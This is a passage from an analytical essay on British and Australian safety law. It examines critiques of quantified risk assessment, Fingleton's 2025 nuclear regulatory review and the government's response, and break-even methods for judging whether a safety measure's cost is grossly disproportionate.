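Some engineers conclude from this lack of data that operators should not calculate the probability of rare disasters at all. Keith Miller, a retired safety engineer, has argued this at greatest length. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) recalls spending ten years on QRA models before an explosion destroyed a water treatment building at a plant in his charge. A heater had ignited vapour from flammable liquid that entered the water from a faulty separator. Nobody died. The models had directed attention to the areas with the most equipment, and the building stood outside the zones they marked as risky. He refused to use QRA for the last twenty years of his career.

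A written argument would also have left out a hazard that nobody had thought of, so the explosion is not enough to discredit numerical estimates. Miller's better evidence comes from the data and methods used to produce them.

### Statistics and prediction

Miller's *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019) distinguishes statistics from prediction. Statistics come from a large, random sample of the kind of event being studied. Fatal road accidents are common enough to provide one, so analysts can measure the effect of seat belts. A prediction is an estimate made without such a sample, and Miller regards it as guesswork however much computing goes into it.

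Good records do not always make prediction possible. Before any cars had an extra brake light in the rear window, nobody could have calculated how many lives it would save, even with excellent crash data, because drivers who could see further ahead might have driven closer together.

*Quantitative risk management and its limits* (2016) gives a more moderate version of this view. It finds that British methods of quantification work for common incidents but are far less successful for rare, high-impact events such as train crashes.

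### The main errors

Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, lists eight errors in risk models. The most damaging is that the data describe the wrong events. HSE's database of offshore leaks holds more than 4,000 releases, but by Miller's count only about 35 were as large as those typical of major accidents. Analysts make up for the scarce data on large leaks by fitting a curve to leaks of all sizes, which Miller compares to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. Small leaks tend to come from worn seals and pitted metal, whereas large ones come from impacts, brittle fracture or a badly isolated pipe.

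The models also treat correlation as cause, because they usually sort leaks by type of equipment. On Piper Alpha, gas escaped at a flange, a bolted pipe joint, where workers had removed a valve and left a loose cover. The models would attribute this leak to the flange, although it had not failed. The causes included mistakes in the permit system and the shift handover. Miller reports that some installations have welded joints instead of flanges because this lowers the calculated risk, although flanges make it easier to inspect and maintain safety equipment.

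An average failure rate can understate a known danger. If only 1% of plants can suffer brittle fracture and an analyst spreads those failures over all plants, the estimate for a vulnerable plant will be a hundred times too low. Miller compares this to learning that a coin is bent, so that the odds are no longer 50/50 but nobody knows what they are.

Another error is to multiply the probabilities of events that are not independent. The chance of throwing two sixes is 1 in 36 because one die cannot affect the other. The failures of two gas alarms are not independent if the same technician calibrates both wrongly.

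The error with the worst consequences outside engineering is to confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. A horse almost certainly has four legs, but a four-legged animal is probably not a horse. Accident records may show how many explosions happened during start-up, but not how often a start-up ends in an explosion, because nobody counts the start-ups without one. When Sally Clark was tried for murdering her two children, an expert put the chance of two cot deaths at 1 in 73 million. That was the chance of two cot deaths in an innocent family, but the jury needed the chance that Clark was innocent given that both children had died. Miller puts the odds at 15 to 1 in favour of innocence. Clark spent three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction.

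Analysts can correct some of these errors, for instance by allowing for safeguards that fail together. The shortage of data on large leaks is harder to fix. Miller found that the data behind a widely used set of failure rates include only 25 leaks from holes wider than 150 mm, divided among 16 types of equipment. So small a sample cannot support rates quoted to four significant figures. It also cannot show that the types are alike, so Miller goes too far in concluding that the differences between them are almost certainly due to chance.

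Some analysts use QRA only to compare options, in the hope that the errors cancel out. Miller replies that if two risks are estimated at 5 and 4, and each estimate could be wrong by 1, the difference between them could be anything from minus 1 to 3. An error that makes both estimates ten times too large doesn't change their ranking, but it makes the estimated benefit of choosing the safer option ten times too large, which can reverse a cost-benefit decision.

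Miller also argues that uncertainty undermines cost-benefit analysis. A correct calculation would average over all the frequencies that might be true, and the highest ones have the most influence on the average. He exaggerates when he claims that once errors exceed a factor of ten, the average tends towards infinity and every safety measure becomes compulsory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true frequency is more than ten times the central estimate, and the errors follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption in risk analysis. The average is then about five times the central estimate. If the 10% chance is instead of a frequency more than a hundred times the central estimate, the average is more than 600 times that estimate. Even the fivefold increase would reverse the result in HSE's explosion example, so the company would have to buy the £200,000 reactor vessel.

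### Whether a court would accept the figures

Miller bases his legal argument on guides that the Royal Statistical Society published for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses after miscarriages of justice like Clark's. He reads them as requiring experts who give probabilistic evidence to be competent in statistics, use representative data, state every assumption and show that variables are independent. He argues that QRA meets none of these requirements and is therefore inadmissible.

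This claim is stronger than the evidence allows. A learned society can advise the courts but does not decide what evidence they admit. Miller also acknowledges that no court has tested the probabilistic part of a major-hazard safety case, so he has no data to support his prediction. He is more convincing when he says that most lawyers would advise against relying on a complex calculation that is easy to attack. A defendant who has to persuade a jury under section 40 would have good reason to take that advice.

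Miller reports that regulators approved his offshore and COMAH safety cases, which contained no quantified risks. This shows that an operator can do without QRA, but not that QRA is worthless.

### The well-reasoned argument

Miller would replace prediction with what he calls a well-reasoned argument. He recommends drafting the argument, looking for gaps, and only then commissioning studies to fill them. The table applies the eleven criteria for such an argument to the petrol tank from earlier examples, using invented details.

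| What the operator must show | Example for the petrol tank |
|---|---|
| 1. It has identified the foreseeable hazards at every stage of the plant's life | Overfilling, leaks, and vapour left behind during cleaning |
| 2. It understands the foreseeable consequences | Vapour could reach the office and ignite |
| 3. It has removed, replaced or reduced the source of danger | The site stores one week's petrol instead of four |
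| 4. It has blocked the routes to an accident | A high-level alarm closes the inlet valve |
| 5. It has limited the harm if an accident happens | A wall contains spills, and the office has a protected exit |
| 6. Each barrier works in the scenarios it is meant for | The valve closes in time even at the fastest pumping rate |
| 7. The barriers are independent and back each other up | A second alarm has its own sensor, power supply and technician |
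| 8. The analysis is detailed enough | The team has traced a Sunday delivery with nobody on site |
| 9. It follows appropriate good practice | The tank meets the industry code |
| 10. It has adopted every other measure unless the cost is greatly disproportionate | Burying the tank would cost millions and would not prevent overfilling |
| 11. It has guarded against design errors | A separate team has checked the design |

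Miller filters hazards in three stages, so the operator has to trace only some of them in full. The first stage covers common hazards that good practice already controls. The operator then groups any unusual hazards that a single barrier could stop. For example, pipework strong enough for every foreseeable pressure deals with all the causes of overpressure. If the operator chooses cheaper, weaker pipes, some causes remain, and it has to trace each one from the first mistake or failure to the barrier that would stop it. For this stage Miller suggests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats the plant as a set of control loops and looks for ways each control action could be unsafe.

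This tracing is the best part of Miller's proposal. A barrier may work every time in one scenario and never in another. An analyst who gives it an average failure rate of 10% treats the failures as random, and may stop before finding the scenario in which the barrier always fails.

Miller does not object to calculating consequences. He used fluid dynamics to model gas releases at his plant and found one that could engulf most of the site within 90 seconds, before staff could reach their assembly points. The company changed its emergency arrangements. He says QRA, by contrast, never taught him anything new. Lord Cullen, who had no stake in promoting QRA, valued it more highly. *Why quantify risks?*, by the risk consultancy DNV, which does have such a stake, reports that he concluded after the Piper Alpha inquiry that QRA helps people understand both the dangers and the precautions against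 them.

The tenth criterion requires a reason for every measure the operator leaves out. Miller thinks that truly unreasonable measures, such as burying a nuclear power station deep enough to make it safe, are obvious. His own cases were less obvious. He argued against keeping the fire-fighting systems on some offshore gas platforms, although analysts using QRA models generally assumed that these systems would halve the risk. He found that the water could not stop a fire from spreading and would create dangerous steam, and that technicians had to fly out by helicopter to maintain the equipment. The regulator reluctantly accepted the argument.

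If the water achieved nothing, even a small risk from the flights would justify removing the system. If it helped a little, someone would have to compare the danger of flying with the danger of fire, and Miller concedes that the answer is unlikely to be known. In all four examples he describes as noteworthy, expensive safety measures were rejected. These examples show that the method can persuade a regulator, but he does not compare accident rates with and without it.

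### The Australian version

Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, who run the Australian consultancy R2A, reach a similar position from the common law. Cranenburgh's summary for Engineers Australia describes their approach as taking all reasonable precautions against all "credible, critical threats". The operator first puts recognised good practice in place, then tests further precautions in the order of the hierarchy of controls. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, Procter (2018), then a partner at R2A, adds a quality assurance system to keep the precautions effective. In *Rail Safety National Law Pressures & the SFAIRP Approach*, Robinson and Francis stress that the operator should record its reasons for rejecting any precaution, because the regulator reviews the process and does not take responsibility for the result.

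They call this approach SFAIRP and contrast it with ALARP, which they describe as reducing risk until it meets a target. This is a fair criticism of companies that stop once they reach a target, but it misdescribes British policy, under which the duty continues even when a risk is broadly acceptable. Like HSE, Australia's rail safety regulator (ONRSR) applies the same tests under both names, as it explains in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021). In *R2A Review*, Francis acknowledges that others have questioned the distinction but stands by it.

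Australian law differs from British law in its wording. Unlike the 1974 Act, Australia's Rail Safety National Law defines "reasonably practicable". The operator must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and minimise those it cannot eliminate. It must weigh the likelihood of the hazard, the degree of harm, what it knows or ought to know, and which remedies are available and suitable. Only then does it consider cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The operator must also keep detailed records of its risk assessments.

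The definition supports Robinson and Francis on the order of the analysis, since the operator looks for remedies before considering their cost. But likelihood is the first item on its list, so an operator cannot ignore it. ONRSR allows a qualitative assessment and advises operators to adopt a measure when uncertain, unless there is a compelling case against it. When an operator considers whether a cost is reasonable, ONRSR still expects at least two risk estimates, one with the measure and one without.

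Other Australian regulators also combine precaution with risk assessment. Robinson, Perera and Francis argue that only criticality and precaution can demonstrate diligence over dams well enough to satisfy a court after a disaster. But Dams Safety NSW's *SFAIRP Guidance Note* (2024) links the duty to risk management and cost-benefit analysis, and requires a risk rating for each dam. WorkSafe WA (2024) lists the precautionary approach as one technique for demonstrating SFAIRP, alongside best practice and engineering risk assessment.

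### Likelihood under another name

Both versions begin by discarding hazards that are not "credible" or "foreseeable", and either word is hard to apply without judging likelihood. Miller cites official offshore guidance that treats a helicopter hitting a platform as foreseeable but an airliner hitting it as unforeseeable. Both collisions are physically possible, and the main difference is that helicopters fly there more often.

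His "double jeopardy" argument has the same problem. He considers a chemical plant where a 200 mm pipe ruptures, the wind is unfavourable and the shutdown system fails. He argues that because these events are independent, the operator can treat the combination as unforeseeable and design for smaller leaks. But independence only justifies multiplying the probabilities. If the pipe ruptures once in 1,000 years, the wind is unfavourable one day in 20 and the shutdown fails one time in 100, the combination occurs once in 2 million years. If the last two figures are one day in three and one time in five, it occurs once in 15,000 years, yet an engineer might describe both cases in the same words.

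Miller replies that experts can judge plausibility without judging probability. A metallurgist may know that a fatigue crack cannot form under certain conditions without knowing how often cracks form under others. This reasoning works when an accident is physically impossible, such as a fire where there is no fuel, but not for the ruptured pipe, where every step is possible and the argument depends on the steps being rare.

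Miller also argues that people who do not understand how an accident could happen will underestimate its probability, while people who do understand can prevent it and so no longer need a prediction. He calls this the Risk Prediction Paradox. The argument often holds for faults such as a wrongly wired alarm, but less so when prevention is expensive. An engineer may fully understand how a wave overtops a sea wall and still have to choose the wall's height. Miller would build for the largest foreseeable wave, but somebody must still decide how rare a wave has to be to count as unforeseeable.

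In Australia, *Common Law Safety Cases* (Robinson, 2006) says that risk is relevant only for testing the value of possible precautions, not for judging the significance of the hazard. The Australian argument relies on the High Court judgment in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), in which Justice Mason required a reasonable person to consider "the magnitude of the risk and the degree of probability of its occurrence" (quoted in Procter, 2019). Robinson's position therefore removes the target level of risk but keeps the estimate, which may be in words.

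Defenders of both versions can reasonably reply that the courts already use foreseeability and have never set a number for it. A stated reason for calling a scenario implausible is also easier to challenge than a figure from a model that few people understand. But the reason has to include a judgement of how rare the scenario is, or an inspector cannot tell whether "unforeseeable" means once in 15,000 years or once in 2 million.

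Miller and colleagues wrote the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' (IMechE) guide to ALARP, but the institution is less opposed to prediction than he is. Its *How engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* allows quantification based on sound statistics and robust data, and accepts that balancing cost and benefit "relies on an understanding of the likelihood of a hazard".

Likelihood also matters when an operator has more hazards than it can study at once. Miller proposes a "proportionality matrix" that sets the depth of analysis by the worst foreseeable consequence, the complexity of the system and the scope for reducing the risk. Its top category covers everything that could kill several people, which on a large chemical site may include dozens of scenarios. Two equally complex processes in this category, with the same scope for reducing the risk, would receive the same depth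 of analysis even if one had nearly failed every year and the other never had.

Miller argues that likelihood should be left out because people would have rated almost all the famous accidents he reviewed as very unlikely beforehand. But he looked only at accidents that happened. To know whether such ratings are useless, he would also need to count the hazards that people rated very unlikely and that never hurt anyone.

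## The view that the test demands too much

John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, thinks the legal duty itself has come to demand too much, at least in the nuclear industry, whereas Miller and Robinson object to the calculations but not to the duty. He led a taskforce on civil and defence nuclear regulation for Keir Starmer, then prime minister. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and made 47 recommendations. Fingleton says he does not want to weaken safety, but he argues that gross disproportion, good practice and general caution have together pushed spending past the point where it protects anyone.

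### How caution accumulates

Fingleton's explanation starts with the system's incentives, which punish failure but cannot reward success. An operator that disagrees with an inspector can argue, which may cause delay and damage its reputation, or it can do what the inspector wants, such as adding a filter and commissioning another study. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to argue. Inspectors will often say that a proposal is not good enough, but they regard it as the operator's job to work out what would be.

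Some of the caution comes from guessing what inspectors want. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked it about this.

Good practice then raises the standard and the cost over time, even if the danger has not increased. Once a new plant has a feature, its safety case becomes evidence of good practice, and the next designer has to match the feature or explain why not.

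Fingleton's fullest example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. It keeps its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as boiling water reactors normally do. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing as good practice a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. They raised alternatives including dual lifting systems and ramps, and one ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton says some of these alternatives would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took significant time and money.

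The same reactor acquired high-efficiency filters on the exhaust from its radioactive waste building and fuel-handling area. According to Fingleton, the filters were expensive and reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year. On the risk model regulators use, this lowers a person's chance of a fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million. Even if 10,000 neighbours benefited that much, the filters would prevent one death in 20,000 years. At UKOPA's figure of £2.5 million per death, they would be worth £125 a year, or £7,500 over a sixty-year life.

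With a proportion factor of 10, the designer would have had to spend up to £75,000 on the filters. If they cost more than that, the existing test did not require them, so the example counts against the people who failed to apply gross disproportion, not the test. The calculation also leaves out accidents. Filters in a fuel-handling area might catch particles from a dropped fuel assembly, a benefit Fingleton does not mention.

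In his third case, by contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued successfully, under existing law, for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility. This saved about £94 million and nine months.

These cases are hard to check. Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind them, because he wanted people to speak openly, and he gives no cost for the filters or the dispute over the fuel pool. But ONR has conceded much of the diagnosis. Paul Fyfe, an ONR director, told the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee in evidence for *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026) that a survey of the regulator's own culture had found people looking for perfection when less would have been enough. ONR had also told the taskforce in September 2025 that challenge was a necessary part of a healthy regulatory system.

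### The dose targets

Fingleton also criticises ONR's numerical targets as too strict. Each target has two levels. The upper one, the Basic Safety Level, corresponds to the boundary of the unacceptable region. Below the lower one, the Basic Safety Objective, ONR does not think it worth spending more of its own time on a safety case. For someone living near a nuclear site, the objective in normal operation is 0.02 mSv a year.

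That figure comes from dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year by a risk of 5% per sievert, which gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. The 5% comes from the linear no-threshold model, the international standard for estimating harm from radiation, under which every dose carries some risk in proportion to its size.

The table applies the same model to the other doses that Fingleton lists.

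| Dose | mSv | Implied chance of a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's objective for the public, per year | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Highest recommended planning level for one source, per year | 0.3 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average person in Britain, all sources, per year | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Average in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |
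| Legal limit for workers, per year | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

A passenger flying to New York receives a radiation dose four times ONR's yearly objective. The average person's dose, mostly from natural background and medical procedures, implies a risk that would fall in HSE's unacceptable region if an employer imposed it. The nuclear industry's international association makes the same comparison in World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), where it complains of a "double standard".

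The comparison proves little by itself, because people who live with a large natural risk are not obliged to accept a small additional one from a neighbour. But HSE used similar comparisons to set its own boundaries, so it has little ground to object to this one. Some critics of the model also think it overstates the harm from very low doses. Its defenders accept that this harm is uncertain, but still consider the model the best tool available.

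The strongest evidence of a ratchet is from 2006, when the nuclear regulator lowered several of its dose objectives in line with a fall in the industry's average doses. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. If an industry does better than it has to and that performance then becomes the expectation, it will eventually stop doing better than required.

ONR's defenders reply that inspectors use the objectives only to decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton answers that ONR also says the objectives reflect modern standards and expectations, and that both operators and inspectors treat them as targets.

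### A duty to do what is proportionate

Fingleton wants ministers, not regulators, to decide how much nuclear risk the country should tolerate, because the decision depends on how society values what it gets in return. By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Ministers can take that benefit into account when they decide how much risk is tolerable, which an inspector considering a filter cannot do.

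He then proposes that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. At present, the duty to reduce risk still applies below that level.

His most far-reaching proposal concerns the legal test. He notes that the courts have been inconsistent about gross disproportion, as *Baker* showed, and that radiation protection bodies abroad speak only of what is proportionate. He proposes regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act that would drop the word "gross" and ask whether a measure is proportionate, given:

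- the nature of the hazard
- its likelihood
- how badly it could hurt people, and how many
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant government or regulatory guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity

In HSE's example of the chemical plant explosion, removing the risk was worth £8,200. With a proportion factor of 10, the present test makes a measure costing £50,000 compulsory. A plain comparison of cost and benefit would not, because the measure costs about six times the benefit. Fingleton does not say where between those two his own test would fall, only that it should "err on the side of proportionality".

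Fingleton also wants operators to use more numbers. Nuclear engineers routinely calculate the probability of accidents, but they seldom compare the result with the cost of a safety measure, and most ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments. He thinks such arguments can lead to disproportionate decisions. An operator finds it difficult to refuse a measure without being able to quantify how little it would achieve.

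### The government's response

The UK government published its first response, *Ways of Working* (2025), in the same month as the review. It sets out nine principles that the industry and its regulators had agreed for applying ALARP, under an overarching instruction to look at all the risks of a site together. Three are about behaviour: being open-minded about how operators demonstrate ALARP, understanding how the other side reaches its judgements, and knowing what regulatory guidance is for. Three are about communication: talking early and regularly, involving the right people in clear roles, and being clear. Under the last three, both sides should respect relevant earlier decisions, oversee their people and processes, and offer routes to a second opinion.

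The principles impose no new requirements, but they encourage inspectors to accept judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates in place of detailed analysis. They also cover when "enough evidence is enough". One sign that this point has been reached is that the remaining risk would be hard to measure or to tell apart from the risks people accept in everyday life.

The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March 2026. It promised to define gross disproportion in legislation, convene an expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk, have regulators review their numerical guidance, and work with the industry to turn safety cases into short, practical documents that operators own and use.

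It is unclear what the government has promised to put into law. In one place it says it will define "grossly disproportionate", and in another that it will define proportionality with regard to Fingleton's suggestions. The first would keep the present test, but the second might replace it. The government also states the present test backwards, as a duty to take measures provided that their benefit is not grossly disproportionate to their cost. Read literally, that would excuse operators from taking the measures that offer the best value. This is presumably a mistake, but it is alarming because the government plans to write the test into law.

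Ministers intend to use section 15 of the Act instead of section 50. That is sensible, because section 15 contains the power to make safety regulations and section 50 mostly concerns procedure. Section 15 also allows regulations to modify the general duties for a specified class of case, so a new definition could apply to nuclear sites alone.

The government called the 0.02 mSv objective overly conservative, but told the panel not to revise the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or HSE's numerical boundaries. The objective is one of those boundaries divided by the model's risk per sievert, so keeping both gives 0.02 mSv again. The panel could still advise ONR to stop deriving its objectives this way, or to let operators stop reducing risk once they meet them.

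### Where the reforms stand

By December 2026 most of the deadlines had passed or were about to.

| Promise | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Consultation by summer 2026, changes final by the end of the year | No consultation appears to have opened |
| Panel on tolerability | Report by June 2026 | Overdue, and apparently still unpublished |
| Revised Safety Assessment Principles | December 2026 | Consultation closed on 18 September; final version awaited |
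| Shorter safety cases | New direction by the end of summer 2026, in use by summer 2027 | ONR has published revised guidance |
| Legislation for a nuclear commission and wider ONR powers | End of 2027 | No bill clearly dedicated to it |

In May, officials told campaigners at an energy department meeting that there was no current definition of proportionality and that they were still studying how one would affect other industries, according to the minutes, DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026). In September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, Wangmo reported.

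The delay affects ONR's revision of its Safety Assessment Principles. The Nuclear Industry Association said in July that the panel's findings would directly inform the revision, but ONR had to open its consultation without them. It may have to publish its numerical objectives before it has been advised on what they should mean, or miss its deadline. Fyfe told MPs that the revision would shorten ONR's guidance by 30% to 40% without changing standards. The revised safety case guidance was already out by September, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

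Parliament may be able to make the rest of the reforms through the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), introduced on 4 November. The bill covers energy regulation and radioactive waste, but its long title does not mention ONR or a nuclear commission. Changing the general duty would not require the bill, since ministers plan to use regulations. Later that month, a committee of MPs still listed regulatory reform among the things the industry's success depended on, according to nuclear-news' *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap* (2026).

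### What critics can fairly say

The government has promised trade unions a consultation and has said that no option it takes forward will reduce the protection of workers or the public. That assurance seems hard to reconcile with a weaker test. If "proportionate" demands less than "not grossly disproportionate", some employers will be able to leave out measures they must now take, like the £50,000 one at the chemical plant. Ministers can adopt the new definition without reducing protection only if the definition changes very little, or if every measure it lets employers drop was protecting no one. The unions' concern would extend well beyond nuclear power if the definition applied to every employer under the Act.

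Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers think, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, that risks that might now stop a licence application "may, in future, be seen as acceptable". New wording would also bring uncertainty. Judges have been interpreting "reasonably practicable" since before 1949, but nobody knows how they would weigh Fingleton's six factors against each other.

The sixth factor is the most contentious, because it assumes agreement about which activities are desirable. Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone at the University of Sussex have long argued that Britain's attachment to civil nuclear power owes much to the skills its nuclear submarines require. If they are right, the benefit that would justify omitting a safeguard is partly military, and people living near a power station may value it differently.

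Independence is another worry. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that responsibility for sponsoring ONR moved on 1 August 2026 from the work and pensions department to the energy department, which promotes nuclear power. Fingleton had noted concerns about such a move and declined to recommend it. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) reports that a panel under Lord Vallance now oversees the reforms and reports to the prime minister's office. Inspectors will know what the government hopes they will decide, although neither change gives ministers control over a safety decision.

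Campaigners at the May meeting asked how the government had allowed for women being more sensitive to radiation than men. According to the minutes, the reply covered dose limits and international practice but did not mention women. The question matters for any rule based on 5% per sievert, because that figure is an average and some groups may be at higher risk.

Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer on the taskforce, told MPs that "complexity is not safety", and Rushton and Finch's pile of bricks suggests that he is right about many documents. But engineers who check safety cases could object to shortening them. Operators of old plants already suffer from missing records, and pages that explain why a team rejected a measure are tempting to cut and hard to reconstruct thirty years later.

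MPs have pressed ONR to be less cautious. Lizzi Collinge, whose constituency includes the Heysham reactors, called it risk-averse "to the point of silliness" and complained that the reactors had to survive a one in 10,000-year earthquake, which she thought geologically unlikely there. Such an earthquake is by definition unlikely everywhere, and engineers work out its size from the area's seismic record, so a quiet site already has a smaller one to withstand. One can fairly question the 10,000-year standard, but not on the grounds of local geology.

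### Knowing when to stop

An operator who answers ONR's question "What more could be done?" without numbers can call the next measure grossly disproportionate, but the argument doesn't show at what point that becomes true, and an inspector can honestly disagree. Because the argument has no natural end and only the operator pays for continuing it, one would expect operators to give in and buy the filter, as Fingleton describes.

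A numerical limit did not end demands for further improvement in the nuclear industry. The nuclear regulator had a figure below which its inspectors should stop asking for more, but operators treated it as a target. ONR's predecessor then lowered the figure because operators had succeeded in meeting it. A numerical limit ends an argument only if operators who reach it are allowed to stop there and regulators do not change it each time the industry improves.

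Fingleton's proposed definition contains no number, so operators and inspectors would probably disagree about "proportionate" much as they now disagree about "gross". His direction to ONR would do more, because an operator whose risk was below 1 in a million could usually stop reducing it. But the operator would first have to calculate that risk. This is feasible for routine discharges, which operators can measure and which supply his most persuasive examples, but much harder for rare accidents. An operator that now satisfies inspectors with good practice alone would have to produce a risk assessment it doesn't currently need, and one with a new kind of reactor might have no credible figure to offer.

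## Whether gross disproportion can be judged without a probability

The operator of a new kind of reactor has no credible estimate of how often accidents would happen, but still has to decide which safety measures it may leave out. Advocates of calculation say that nobody can judge a cost grossly disproportionate to a risk of unknown size. Miller replies that truly unreasonable measures are obvious. Both are partly right, since an operator often needs to know only whether a measure would reduce the risk by more or less than a certain amount, which is easier than estimating the risk itself.

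### Judgements with no estimate

Some measures are so cheap and so clearly useful that no plausible estimate of the risk would justify rejecting them. HSE gives the example of Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into the narrow streets of a London suburb each year. In 1993 HSE staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair. They saw overcrowding, and workers dismantling rides while crowds were still there. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", without estimating frequencies, and found that simple changes to the layout and organisation would remove some hazards and greatly reduce others. The organisers and local authorities agreed a series of measures, and HSE found significant improvements the next year.

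The practice of comparable operators is a second kind of evidence. The Coal Board in *Edwards* had already supported more than half of its other roads, which made it hard to argue that supporting one more was unreasonable. In its withdrawn circular on ALARP policy, HSE suggested looking at comparable cases to decide when a disproportion is gross. If similar plants have fitted a valve and stayed in business, the cost is evidently bearable. Their experience is weaker evidence that the valve is worth having, because operators may have copied one another, and the first plant of its kind has no comparable plants to look at.

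Sometimes one option is at least as good as another in every respect. If two alarms for a petrol tank cost the same, and one also works during a power cut, the operator can choose it without knowing how often tanks catch fire. Similar reasoning supports Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. Since industry has alternatives, HSE considers the effort of controlling it disproportionate. But if one alarm survives power cuts and the other survives floods, the operator has to judge which happens more often. Even when one alarm is clearly better, it may not be worth buying.

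A terrible outcome justifies a large cost only if it is likely enough, so the worst credible harm alone cannot show whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. The word "credible" does not specify how likely the harm is. HSE looks only at the worst credible harm when it calls £1 million obviously proportionate for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* gives an example of the overspending this approach can lead to. It finds that the United States spent over a trillion dollars more on domestic security in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, and calls the increase excessive. It attributes this partly to officials' "probability neglect", meaning that they concentrated on worst cases and paid too little attention to how likely they were.

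### The break-even method

An analyst can judge gross disproportion without a probability by working backwards from the cost to the benefit that would justify it. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this to American regulators who cannot quantify the benefits of a rule. He gives the example of a company that is considering investing in some flats but doesn't know what rent they will fetch. The company needs $800 a month to make the investment worthwhile, and worse flats nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead without a forecast.

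The same reasoning fits the British test. Under HSE's rule, an operator may leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the proportion factor, F. Suppose the measure costs C, lasts T years and reduces the yearly probability of an accident by p, and each accident causes a loss worth L. Ignoring discounting, the benefit is p × T × L. The operator must therefore adopt the measure if:

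p ≥ C ÷ (F × T × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which can be calculated without accident records. It is about 1 in 47,000 a year for HSE's £1 million measure, using the values from HSE's plant-explosion example and a factor of 10.

The two cases below are illustrations with invented figures. Each death counts as £2.5 million.

| | Second alarm on a petrol tank | Containment building for a new type of gas store |
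|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | £20,000 | £20 million |
| Life (T) | 20 years | 40 years |
| Loss per accident (L) | £25 million (10 deaths) | £500 million (200 deaths) |
| Proportion factor (F) | 10 | 10 |
| Break-even probability, per year | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Experts' estimates of the yearly reduction | 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million |

The operator must fit the alarm even though the experts on the petrol tank disagree by a factor of more than 30, because their lowest estimate is still 25 times the break-even probability. To leave the alarm out, the operator would have to argue that it prevents less than one fire in 250,000 years. The choice of proportion factor doesn't change this conclusion. With a factor of 1, the break-even probability would be 1 in 25,000, which is still below every estimate.

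The gas store is harder to judge. Suppose three experts put the reduction at 1 in 2,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million. Two of these estimates are below the break-even probability, so a majority of the experts would leave the building out. But the average of the three is about 1 in 5,400, which is high enough to make the building compulsory. The result here also depends on the proportion factor. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), describe a factor above about 30 as rare. At 30 the break-even probability falls to 1 in 30,000, and the second expert's estimate is then high enough to require the building.

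Farber (2014), replying to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?*, warns against the majority's approach because a small chance that the harm is far above the break-even point may justify the measure, even if the harm is probably below it. One formal alternative Farber describes takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. For the gas store, the building becomes compulsory once the most pessimistic expert's estimate gets about 20% of the weight and the most optimistic expert's gets the rest. The experts cannot say what the weight should be, because it depends on how cautious society wants to be.

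Farber also doubts that people who cannot estimate a risk can reliably say how large or small it might be. Officials failed to foresee that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown, and an agency that approves similar projects for years without an accident may come to dismiss the danger. This objection hardly affects the petrol tank example, because the lowest estimate could be 20 times too high without changing the answer. It would be serious if the lowest estimate were just above the break-even probability.

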